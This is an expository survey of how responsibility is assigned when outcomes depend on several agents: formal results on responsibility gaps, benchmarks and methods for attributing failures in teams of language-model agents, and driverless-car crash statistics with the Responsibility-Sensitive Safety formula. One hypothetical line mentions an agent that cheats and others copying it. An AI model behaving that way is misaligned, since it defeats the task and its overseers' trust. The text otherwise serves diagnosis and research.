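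Naumov and Tao keep the strong version of the first premise, on which an agent must have been able to prevent the outcome whatever the others did. They prove that, when everyone can see all earlier moves, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that every run includes a point at which one agent could have forced either result. In their example, a dean can decide alone or pass the question to a committee of three. The committee members are never individually responsible, but the dean always is, because the dean could have decided alone. By this standard, most ordinary committees have gaps. Naumov and Tao contrast this with a 2022 result by Duijf and Van De Putte, who define responsibility by whether people made their best effort and can describe gap-free committees without referring to dictators.

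One can also reject the third premise and hold the group responsible. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) distinguishes the requirement that, for every undesirable outcome, some group is at least partly responsible from the stricter requirement that some individual is. The engineers' 3–0 vote can meet the first without meeting the second. Baier and colleagues start with groups but still assign individual shares. Each engineer gets 1/3 because any two of them could have stopped the release.

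Another response is to look for whoever created the gap. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) points to managers who assign tasks so badly that nobody is responsible for the result. If the managers had no way to assign them better, leaders may be at fault for failing to define the managers' roles. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) studies how many such levels are needed to close a gap. It proves that checking whether a given number of levels is enough is computationally hard, and that each added level moves the problem into a harder class.

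Designers can also try to prevent gaps in advance. Mohsen and Naumov propose *peer oversight*, which requires at least k agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome. They prove that if some distribution of the decisions among agents achieves this, then k agents are enough, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such a distribution. With k = 2, if a single rogue agent causes harm, at least one other agent could have prevented it.

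If A can write sound code and B can reject any change, both are responsible for a shipped defect by this standard, because either could have prevented it whatever the other did. But if A makes an error and B correctly rejects the change, the harm is that users don't get a working feature. B couldn't have delivered the feature by approving faulty code, and A couldn't have guaranteed it because B might have rejected sound code too. By Mohsen and Naumov's definition, neither is responsible. If one agent both wrote and approved the code, it would be responsible for the missing feature, but it would also be the only agent responsible for a shipped defect, and no other agent could catch the defect first.

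## Finding the agent at fault in teams of language models

When a team of language models fails at a task, its developers mainly want to know which agent to fix. Researchers use the term *failure attribution* for identifying the responsible agent and the step at which it made its mistake from the log of a failed run. Someone has to follow every agent's reasoning to do this, and the log can be more than a hundred steps long. Since 2025, several groups have tried using language models to do it instead. The models have improved quickly, but the groups disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

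### Decisive errors

Most of this work builds on a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The agents take turns, so exactly one of them acts at each step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t of a failed run. We replace the mistake with a correct action, leave all earlier steps unchanged, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

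Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

This is the but-for test, restricted to mistakes. A run can contain several decisive errors, in which case Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

The definition is somewhat unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which suggests that later mistakes disappear too. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let the system continue on its own from the corrected step, so later agents can still make mistakes.

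Suppose agent A makes a fatal error at step 3 and agent B makes an unrelated fatal error at step 8. If we correct A's error and everything after it, the run succeeds, so A's error is decisive. If we correct only A's error and B repeats its mistake, the run still fails. Correcting only B's error doesn't help either, so on this second reading the run has no decisive error.

### Three rules for the same failure

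Suppose the author, A, makes an error, the reviewer, B, misses it, and a defect ships. Both mistakes are decisive, because correcting either would have kept the defect from users. To attribute the defect to one agent, we need a rule for choosing between A and B.

Zhang and colleagues' rule picks A, whose mistake came first. It would likewise pick the first agent to cheat in a team whose other members copied that agent.

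Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, hold that a mistake is not yet decisive while an agent whose job is to check for such mistakes can still catch it. If one agent makes up a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, they blame the verifier.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, also picks B, but for a different reason. Shah's program returns to a step, has the same model decide again, and lets the run continue, repeating this many times to count how often the bad outcome occurs. If A writes the change again, a defect ships in the usual 2% of the repeats. If A's error stays in place and B reviews it again, a defect ships in 10%. The original run ended in a defect, so its chance counts as 100%. A fresh decision by A lowers that chance by 98 percentage points, and one by B lowers it by 90.

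Shah chooses the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is B's review, because no new decision after that step can save the run. Shah doesn't choose the step with the larger effect, because repeating a step also means redoing everything after it. If A's first step was to pick a file name, repeating that harmless choice would also lower the chance of failure by 98 points, since A would then write the code again.

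The rules also respond differently if we change what B can do or is supposed to do.

| Situation | Earliest decisive error | Missed duty to check | Last step that could still save the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| B usually catches such errors but missed this one | A | B | B |
| B's job is to check, but it never catches such errors | A | B | A |
| B usually catches such errors, but checking isn't its job | A | A | B |

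The middle column follows what Chen and colleagues write about duties. Their paper also formally defines the decisive step as the first one after which every possible continuation fails. By that definition, A would be at fault in the second row and B in the third, as under Shah's rule.

The choice of rule affects how researchers test their programs. A program that always found the earliest decisive error would get the first row wrong on a test that uses the duty rule, even if it had analyzed the run correctly.

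### Who&When

To test how well language models find the agent at fault, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 teams. The teams tried to answer practical questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a new team for each question, and no run took more than ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand, and some took as many as 130 steps.

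Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels and settled these cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, find the mistake in each log. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly picked which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of team and over tests with and without the correct answer to the team's question.

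| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Different methods achieved the two best figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, though people often quote them together. GPT-4o was better at identifying the agent when it read the whole log at once, and better at identifying the step when it went through the log step by step. Even with the step-by-step method, it was barely better than guessing at identifying the step, and on the longest logs every method's step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

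The results were more useful in aggregate. For Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use that finding to decide which agent to improve first, even though many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

### What a fuller record adds

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If agent B approves a faulty change, the log may not show whether B overlooked the error or never received the faulty file. Chen and colleagues estimate that this missing information prevents developers from reliably diagnosing at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

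The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs and records the instructions, messages and tool results that each agent received. Of the runs, 176 come from teams, including Magentic-One. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single language model that repairs software. In those runs, the benchmark assigns fault to one of the system's parts, such as its planning or its use of tools.

Chen and colleagues tested a program that could search through the records before giving its answer.

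| What the program could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| The full record, and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

The paper reports that full records raise step accuracy from 17% to 30%, a relative improvement of 76%. Being able to re-run the system added only three more percentage points. The program made limited use of re-runs, mainly to test a few steps it had already flagged as possible errors.

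Early mistakes were the hardest to find. For Magentic-One, the program found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third, 19% in the second and 52% in the last. A bad plan can look reasonable until a search based on it fails many steps later, while a late failure often leaves an obvious trace, such as two web pages that contradict each other.

### The best results of late 2026

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o at the same task. When GPT-4o read the whole log without knowing the correct answer, it found the right step in 13.5% of Who&When's runs by assembled teams and 3.5% of those by the hand-built team. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave whole logs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, and it scored 46.4% for the assembled teams and 22.4% for the hand-built team.

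Changing how the model reads the log raised step accuracy for assembled teams from 46.4% to 55.2%. One copy of the model first draws a graph showing which agents reused which earlier results. Another copy then starts from a suspicious step and follows the links backwards, checking the original log before it shifts the blame to an earlier agent. The gain came mainly from failures that occurred later in the log.

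Jin and colleagues record a model's internal activity as it processes each step of the log, then train a small network to recognise the activity that goes with decisive errors, instead of asking the model for a diagnosis. This method found the right step in 33.3% of the hand-built team's runs.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, repeatedly trained a small model of nine billion parameters while revising the software around it, such as its prompts and tools. They also tested larger models, and their comparison includes Who&When Pro, a much bigger successor to Who&When with more than 6,000 text-only runs.

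The table gives the highest scores in these three papers. The two figures in a row usually come from different systems.

| Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 72.4% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| Who&When Pro, without training on it | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Who&When Pro, after training on it | not reported | 91.4% |

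The 72.4% for the hand-built team comes from a system called CHIEF running on a DeepSeek model. When Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF's published code with Claude Opus 5, it scored 51.7%. This part of the benchmark has just 58 runs, so one run changes the score by 1.7 points and small differences mean little.

On TraceElephant, Su and colleagues' system found the right agent in 70.8% of runs but the right step in 28.9%. The same small model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning found the right step in 38.4%. A developer would choose the first system to find which agent to fix and the second to find where to look in the log.

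The high scores on Who&When Pro are partly due to easier questions. Jin and colleagues found that a random guess picks the right step 26% of the time there, compared with 6% in runs by Who&When's hand-built team. Their 91.4% score also depends on training with other runs from the same benchmark. The best model without such training, Qwen3.8-Max, found the right step in 72.4% of runs but the right agent in only 65.0%. Only one agent acts at each step, so identifying the step should also identify the agent. Some of the model's errors about agents are therefore probably slips in naming them rather than failures of diagnosis.

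### Experts who disagree

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, they hired three experts to read 289 runs by teams of agents. Each expert worked alone, marked every step that helped cause the failure, and described what the agent should have done instead.

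Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, depending on which of them one compares. They often had different ideas of how the team should have approached the task. One expert might expect the team to search the web first and call it a mistake to start by writing code, while another would accept either.

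Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions. In and colleagues deliberately did not tell the experts what makes a step a failure, so one expert might mark only the original mistake and another every step that made things worse. The experts who labelled TraceElephant had a rule to follow, and they agreed fairly well even before discussing their answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. The two benchmarks measure agreement differently, so we can't say how much the rule helped, but the results suggest that experts disagree less when they answer the same question.

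In and colleagues keep all three experts' opinions and rank the steps by how many experts marked them. A model diagnoses each run three times, and its answers are used to make a ranking of the same kind. The score measures how well the two rankings match, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by the hand-built team, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on runs by assembled teams, where random rankings scored 0.31.

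The MP-Bench paper concludes that models looked bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. This is probably part of the explanation, since a model that agrees with one expert shouldn't fail because the benchmark recorded another's opinion. But MP-Bench also used newer models, different runs and a score that gives partial credit, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. A score of 0.44 on longer runs also leaves a lot of room for improvement.

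### Being right without reading the log

Labels can also make a program look better than it is. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step without reading the log. The rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three of their datasets. GPT-4o, which read the logs, scored lower on all three.

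The runs in these datasets have only one agent to diagnose, a language model that serves customers of an airline or an online shop. Another language model plays the customer, but nobody assigns fault to it. In most failures, the agent gave up when it could still have completed the request, often by passing the customer to a human. No earlier step had made failure inevitable, so Naagarajan and Streif labelled the step at which the agent gave up. This step is nearly always at or close to the end, which is why the rule works so well.

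They then used replay to search each failed run for the first change to the company's database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a change. When they scored only failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

The agent still made a mistake in the other 530 runs by giving up. This can be a decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because a better action at that point might have saved the run. But the agent could have recovered at any time before it gave up, so there is less reason to single out one step.

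With the same model, the proportion of failures with a confirmed step was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In a newer set of tests with a different model, it was 87% for a telephone company. Naagarajan and Streif recommend that every benchmark publish this proportion and that researchers report how far a program beats the best rule based only on position.

Such rules are much less accurate for teams of agents. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right for 16% of the runs by assembled teams, and always naming the last step is right for 12% of the runs by the hand-built team. GPT-4o reached only 8.8% for the hand-built team with the best of the three methods described above. The best results of 2026, at 55.2% and 33.3%, are well above both rules, so they must reflect information in the logs.

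### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Testing whether a diagnosis repairs the run can avoid arguments about labels. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this with failures by single agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. The diagnosing model receives the whole run and the fact that it failed, but not the reason. It must name one step and one replacement action for that step.

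The benchmark restores the shop to its exact state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent finish the task by itself. It does this five times. The diagnosing model can't pass on hidden advice, because the benchmark deletes any free-text explanation from the new action.

The agent might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis therefore run a *placebo*, in which they restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action, and again let it continue five times. The score, which they call *causal repair*, is

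causal repair = (1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a_t)

Here a′ is the new action at step t, a_t is the original action, k is 5, and Y_j is 1 if the jth attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the benchmark, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when the original action was repeated at a randomly chosen step. Without a placebo, a worthless diagnosis could have received credit for those successes.

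In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed because its final email was missing or incomplete. The table shows what 13 models suggested.

| Suggested change | Models | Successes after the change | Successes with the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a better email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Write a better email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 points |
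| Look up a certain order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

A change at either step 34 or step 43 could repair the run, but a benchmark that labels a single step would count one of them as wrong. The change at step 42 was one step away from the most popular answer, but it made the run worse.

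Across 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points and the worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of real differences between the models. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Haiku's score rose to +47.4. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

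How often a model agreed with other models about where a run went wrong was a poor predictor of how well it repaired the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of the failures, more than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair.

Naming the last step didn't work well here either. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to change the last one. Canale and Soulis contrast this with Naagarajan and Streif's 67% to 96%, and describe that range as a finding about existing benchmarks in general. But it comes from only three sets of single-agent runs, and the contrast with benchmarks for teams is much smaller.

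Canale and Soulis point out that their score rewards an effective repair, which may not be at the original cause. If we used the same score for A and B, correcting B would score much higher than correcting A, even though A wrote the error. Replacing A's error with sound code always prevents the defect. But the placebo, which repeats A's error and gives B another chance to review it, prevents the defect 90% of the time, so correcting A scores only +10 points. Replacing B's approval with a rejection also always prevents the defect, while repeating the approval never does, so correcting B scores +100 points. These scores should therefore not be read as shares of the blame.

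### Failures that need two errors

Many failed runs contain more than one mistake. Naagarajan and Streif examined TRAIL, another collection of labelled runs, and found that 81% of its 143 runs had several marked errors, with an average of four per run. Methods that test one step at a time can give misleading results on such runs.

Shah demonstrates this with an artificial three-step run that ends badly only if the first two steps both go wrong. The paper's figures imply that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time. Suppose both steps went wrong, and we keep some of the original decisions and remake the others.

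| Original decisions kept | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

When Shah's program reruns the first step, it also reruns the second, and the chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.09. When it reruns only the second step, the chance falls to 0.30. These reductions of 0.91 and 0.70 add up to 1.61, but rerunning both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91. If we blame the last step that could still have saved the run, we blame only the second, even though the first was just as necessary for the bad outcome.

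Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, which here averages each decision's effect over the two orders in which one could restore the original decisions. Restoring a decision first raises the chance of a bad outcome by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30, and restoring it second raises it by 0.70, from 0.30 to 1. The average is 0.455 for each step, for a total of 0.91. Shah's program, which estimates these values by sampling, gave the first two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant third step about zero.

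We can do the same for the shipped defect. If A and B both decide again, a defect ships 2% of the time. The chance is 10% if we keep only A's error and 20% if we keep only B's approval. A's share is the average of 0.08 and 0.80, or 0.44, and B's is the average of 0.18 and 0.90, or 0.54. B's share is slightly larger because its mistake was less likely.

Shapley values also help with overdetermination, where no single correction would have saved the run. If a mistake at either of the first two steps in Shah's example were enough to cause the bad outcome, the chance of that outcome would be 0.51 with both decisions made afresh and 1 with either original mistake restored. Each step would get half of the 0.49 difference.

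Shah checked these methods against artificial runs with known answers, and the demonstrations used simulated tools. In a working team, replaying a step could send a second email or issue another refund, so developers would need a copy of the environment where they can repeat actions safely. Exact Shapley values would also require several continuations for every combination of steps, so for a log of a hundred steps, a developer would have to use sampling or first narrow the search to a few suspicious steps.

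## Crashes between driverless cars and human drivers

Investigators can't rerun a road crash with one step changed, as developers can with a team of language models, but driverless cars have shared the road with human drivers long enough to produce detailed collision statistics. Most of these statistics concern Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. To interpret them, readers need to know whether they count crashes the car was involved in, was at fault for, or could have avoided.

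### Three ways to count one collision

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), and a human driver follows 12 metres behind at the same speed. The driverless car mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle and brakes hard, at 8 m/s². The human driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The human driver would have needed a gap of nearly 20 metres to stop in time, and so runs into the back of the driverless car.

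| | Driverless car | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Involved in the crash | Yes | Yes |
| At fault | No | Yes |
| Could have avoided it | Yes | Yes |

Most people would blame the human driver for following too closely, although a court might also ask why the driverless car braked for a bag. The driverless car could still have avoided the crash by braking at 4 m/s², since the human driver would then have stopped about 6 metres short of it. This calculation holds the human driver's policy fixed by assuming the same reaction time and braking.

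Fault can be hard to establish in real crashes. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* describes a collision on a Los Angeles freeway in May 2024. According to Waymo, the other car was traveling at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone, but the authorities could not say who was at fault. Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not include the crash because a test driver was behind the wheel.

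In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, judged the automated car's role in 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Their sample covers several companies and includes some cars with test drivers. In 53 rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the car in front only 3 times, but they judged it the likely or possible main contributor in 7. So in at least 4 crashes, they thought the automated car might be mainly responsible even though it was hit from behind.

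Across all 159 crashes, the automated car struck the other party in 22 and was a likely or possible main contributor in 23. These totals are close partly by coincidence, because the two counts differ within types of crash. In angled collisions, the automated car struck the other vehicle 6 times and was a likely or possible main contributor 3 times. In crashes with cyclists, it struck the cyclist once and was a likely or possible main contributor 3 times.

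### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer crashes. These figures count every injury crash a vehicle was involved in, including those that were entirely someone else's fault.

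To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road being compared, which excludes freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates differ a lot within a city. Finally, they raise the injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. A peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), applied the same approach to the first 56.7 million miles.

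The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the count. Waymo counts its own cars in the same way, which makes the comparison fair as a measure of involvement. But both figures include a full crash for every vehicle counted, regardless of how much each one contributed to causing it.

The reduction also varies with the type of crash. The table shows injury crashes.

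| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the human benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. This is expected of a car that rarely causes crashes, because a driver can do little about being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the car in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, but there were only 13 such crashes, so this difference may be due to chance.

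### What outside researchers found

Teoh and colleagues used a different method from Waymo's and covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

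The overall results are similar, but the benchmarks behind them can be very different. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, which covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to busy streets. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the first benchmark and 76% fewer than the second, although the second comparison rests on only five Waymo crashes. The size of the cars' advantage therefore depends on which human drivers they are compared with.

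Driverless cars can also be compared with people who drive for a living. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) put Waymo at 14.1 crashes of any kind per million miles in San Francisco, against 15.5 for Uber drivers. Waymo had driven less than a million miles there without a driver, so its rate is based on only about 14 crashes and is weak evidence about the fleet in 2026. Waymo says that no public data would support such a comparison across a wide range of crashes. Teoh and colleagues say that the usual benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could.

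Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because there are fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using federal crash reports from all operators. In one comparison, 14% of driverless crashes caused an injury when the car was empty and 44% when it was occupied, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

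This doesn't explain the 82% reduction. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%. The human figure for airbag crashes isn't corrected for unreported ones, so if anything the comparison understates the difference.

This comparison isn't possible for most of Waymo's competitors. Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

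### Insurance claims as a measure of fault

Waymo doesn't publish fault for individual crashes because it considers fault a legal question. It refers instead to studies of liability insurance, which pays for harm the insured party is responsible for causing to others. In the bag example, the claim would normally go to the human driver's insurer, and none would be recorded against the driverless car.

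The insurer Swiss Re led the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles. In it, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the next study, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities.

| Compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
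|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | −88% | −92% |
| Human drivers of recent models | −86% | −90% |

The second row matters because newer cars often brake automatically in an emergency. If Waymo's advantage came mainly from its modern vehicles, it would have shrunk much more in this comparison.

The 92% drop in injury claims is larger than the 82% drop in injury crashes. We would expect this if many of Waymo's remaining crashes were other drivers' fault, but the two figures cover different periods and benchmarks, so the gap is only weak evidence of that. Claims are also an imperfect record of fault, since an insurer may settle a doubtful case to avoid the cost of a dispute. Waymo also collaborated on the research. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' trade body, still wants credible data on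 the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

### A formula for blame

Insurers and courts assign fault after a crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose rules that a car could follow beforehand to make sure it is never to blame. The three researchers, from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, call these rules *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. They argue that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it. But it can take reasonable care and allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

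The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. A following car must keep at least this distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car keeps accelerating at a until the response time ends. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

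Take the two cars at 15 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is

15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1 = 38 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the situation is *dangerous*, and each car has to make a *proper response*. After its response time, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. Similar rules cover sideways movement, oncoming traffic and right of way. A car that fails to respond properly before a crash is responsible for it.

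The human driver in the example was 12 metres behind and did not try to drop back, so that driver is to blame under the basic rule. The driverless car braked at exactly 8 m/s², which the rule allows even for a plastic bag. But another RSS rule requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. The driverless car could have kept going, so it might share the blame under this rule.

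Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road always responds properly, there will be no collisions. Before two cars can collide, the gap between them must become unsafe. Proper responses then keep the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the danger has passed, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a computer theorem prover to confirm that the rule prevents collisions between a car and the one in front.

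The proof depends on the assumptions about other drivers. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined these assumptions in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, part of a joint project with Intel, whose test cars used RSS. The braking ability of the car in front is unknown, and the following car's own braking varies with tyre wear, slope and ice. Assuming the worst case for every value would make the car too cautious for anyone to want. In the example, assuming the front car could stop instantly would raise the safe distance from 38 to 52 metres.

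Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the formula misses, because it checks only where the cars come to rest. Suppose the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after one second without accelerating and then brakes at 6 m/s². The formula gives 5.6 metres as a sufficient gap. But the rear car is going faster than the front car for the first part of the manoeuvre, and it needs a gap of 6 metres to avoid hitting the front car before they stop. They add a second calculation for cases where the rear car has better brakes.

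Reaction times also make blame harder to assign. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that the moment when the situation became dangerous may then differ between the two cars in a crash, and that it isn't obvious that every crash has such a moment.

The choice of values is the more serious difficulty for attribution. Under the values above, the driver behind would still be at fault after leaving 20 metres. But with a response time of half a second and minimum braking of 6 m/s², which might suit a computer, the safe distance would be 15 metres, so the same gap would be acceptable. The formula makes the assumptions behind a verdict explicit, but it can't show that they are fair. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others.

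### Putting a different driver in a fatal crash

Judging whether a driver could have avoided a crash requires estimating what would have happened if that driver had acted differently. Waymo researchers did this by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

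The 82% result is better evidence of skill than the first result. If a driver caused a crash by speeding through a red light, almost any law-abiding replacement would prevent it, but a replacement for the responding driver still has to handle the other driver's mistake. The 82% also shows that either driver could have prevented many of the crashes, so the percentages can't be shares of one total. A human responder who failed to avoid one of these crashes isn't necessarily to blame, since Waymo's software may react faster than any reasonable person could.

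Simulations like these must specify what the other driver does after the software departs from the original events. In *log replay*, the other driver repeats the recorded movements, which corresponds to holding the other agent's actions fixed. In a *reactive simulation*, a model of a driver responds to the new situation, which corresponds to holding the other agent's policy fixed.

The choice can change whether a crash happens. The table compares two tests of new software, again with both cars at 15 m/s and 12 metres apart.

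| What the driverless car did in the recording | What the new software does | Log replay | Reactive simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not brake | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Crash | Driver behind stops 6 metres short |
| Braked at 4 m/s² | Waits one second, then brakes at 8 m/s² | Driver behind stops 7 metres short | Crash |

In the first test, the recorded driver had no reason to slow down, so the replayed car drives straight into the braking car. Log replay shows a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. In the second, the recorded driver starts braking after one second in response to the original manoeuvre, which happens to be when the new software brakes, so log replay misses a crash. A developer who relied on log replay might reject the gentler software and approve the more dangerous software.

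The accuracy of a reactive simulation is limited by its model of human drivers, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking such a model is as hard as checking the car itself. A simulator might predict the crash rate of one version of the software almost perfectly and still be wrong about the next. If the new version does something odd once in a hundred million times, and this confuses people into crashing, the simulator may miss those crashes because its simulated drivers have never encountered that behaviour.

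*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with test drivers aboard, also counts simulated crashes alongside real ones. The only crash in which Waymo's car hit the vehicle in front was simulated, and it happened after the other driver cut in and immediately braked. In an event like that, a small change in the simulated driver's behavior could determine whether a crash is counted.

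### How a cautious car could affect other drivers

A driverless car that brakes early and often might surprise the drivers behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their rules to permit fairly assertive driving because they expected very defensive cars to confuse human drivers and block traffic.

Jang's comparison of rear-end crashes shows how such an effect could distort the statistics. Because mileage figures are unavailable for most companies, Jang divides the number of times driverless cars hit the car in front by the number of times another driver hit them from behind. The second number stands in for miles driven, since any car on the road risks being hit. The ratio is 0.121 for driverless cars and 1 for human drivers.

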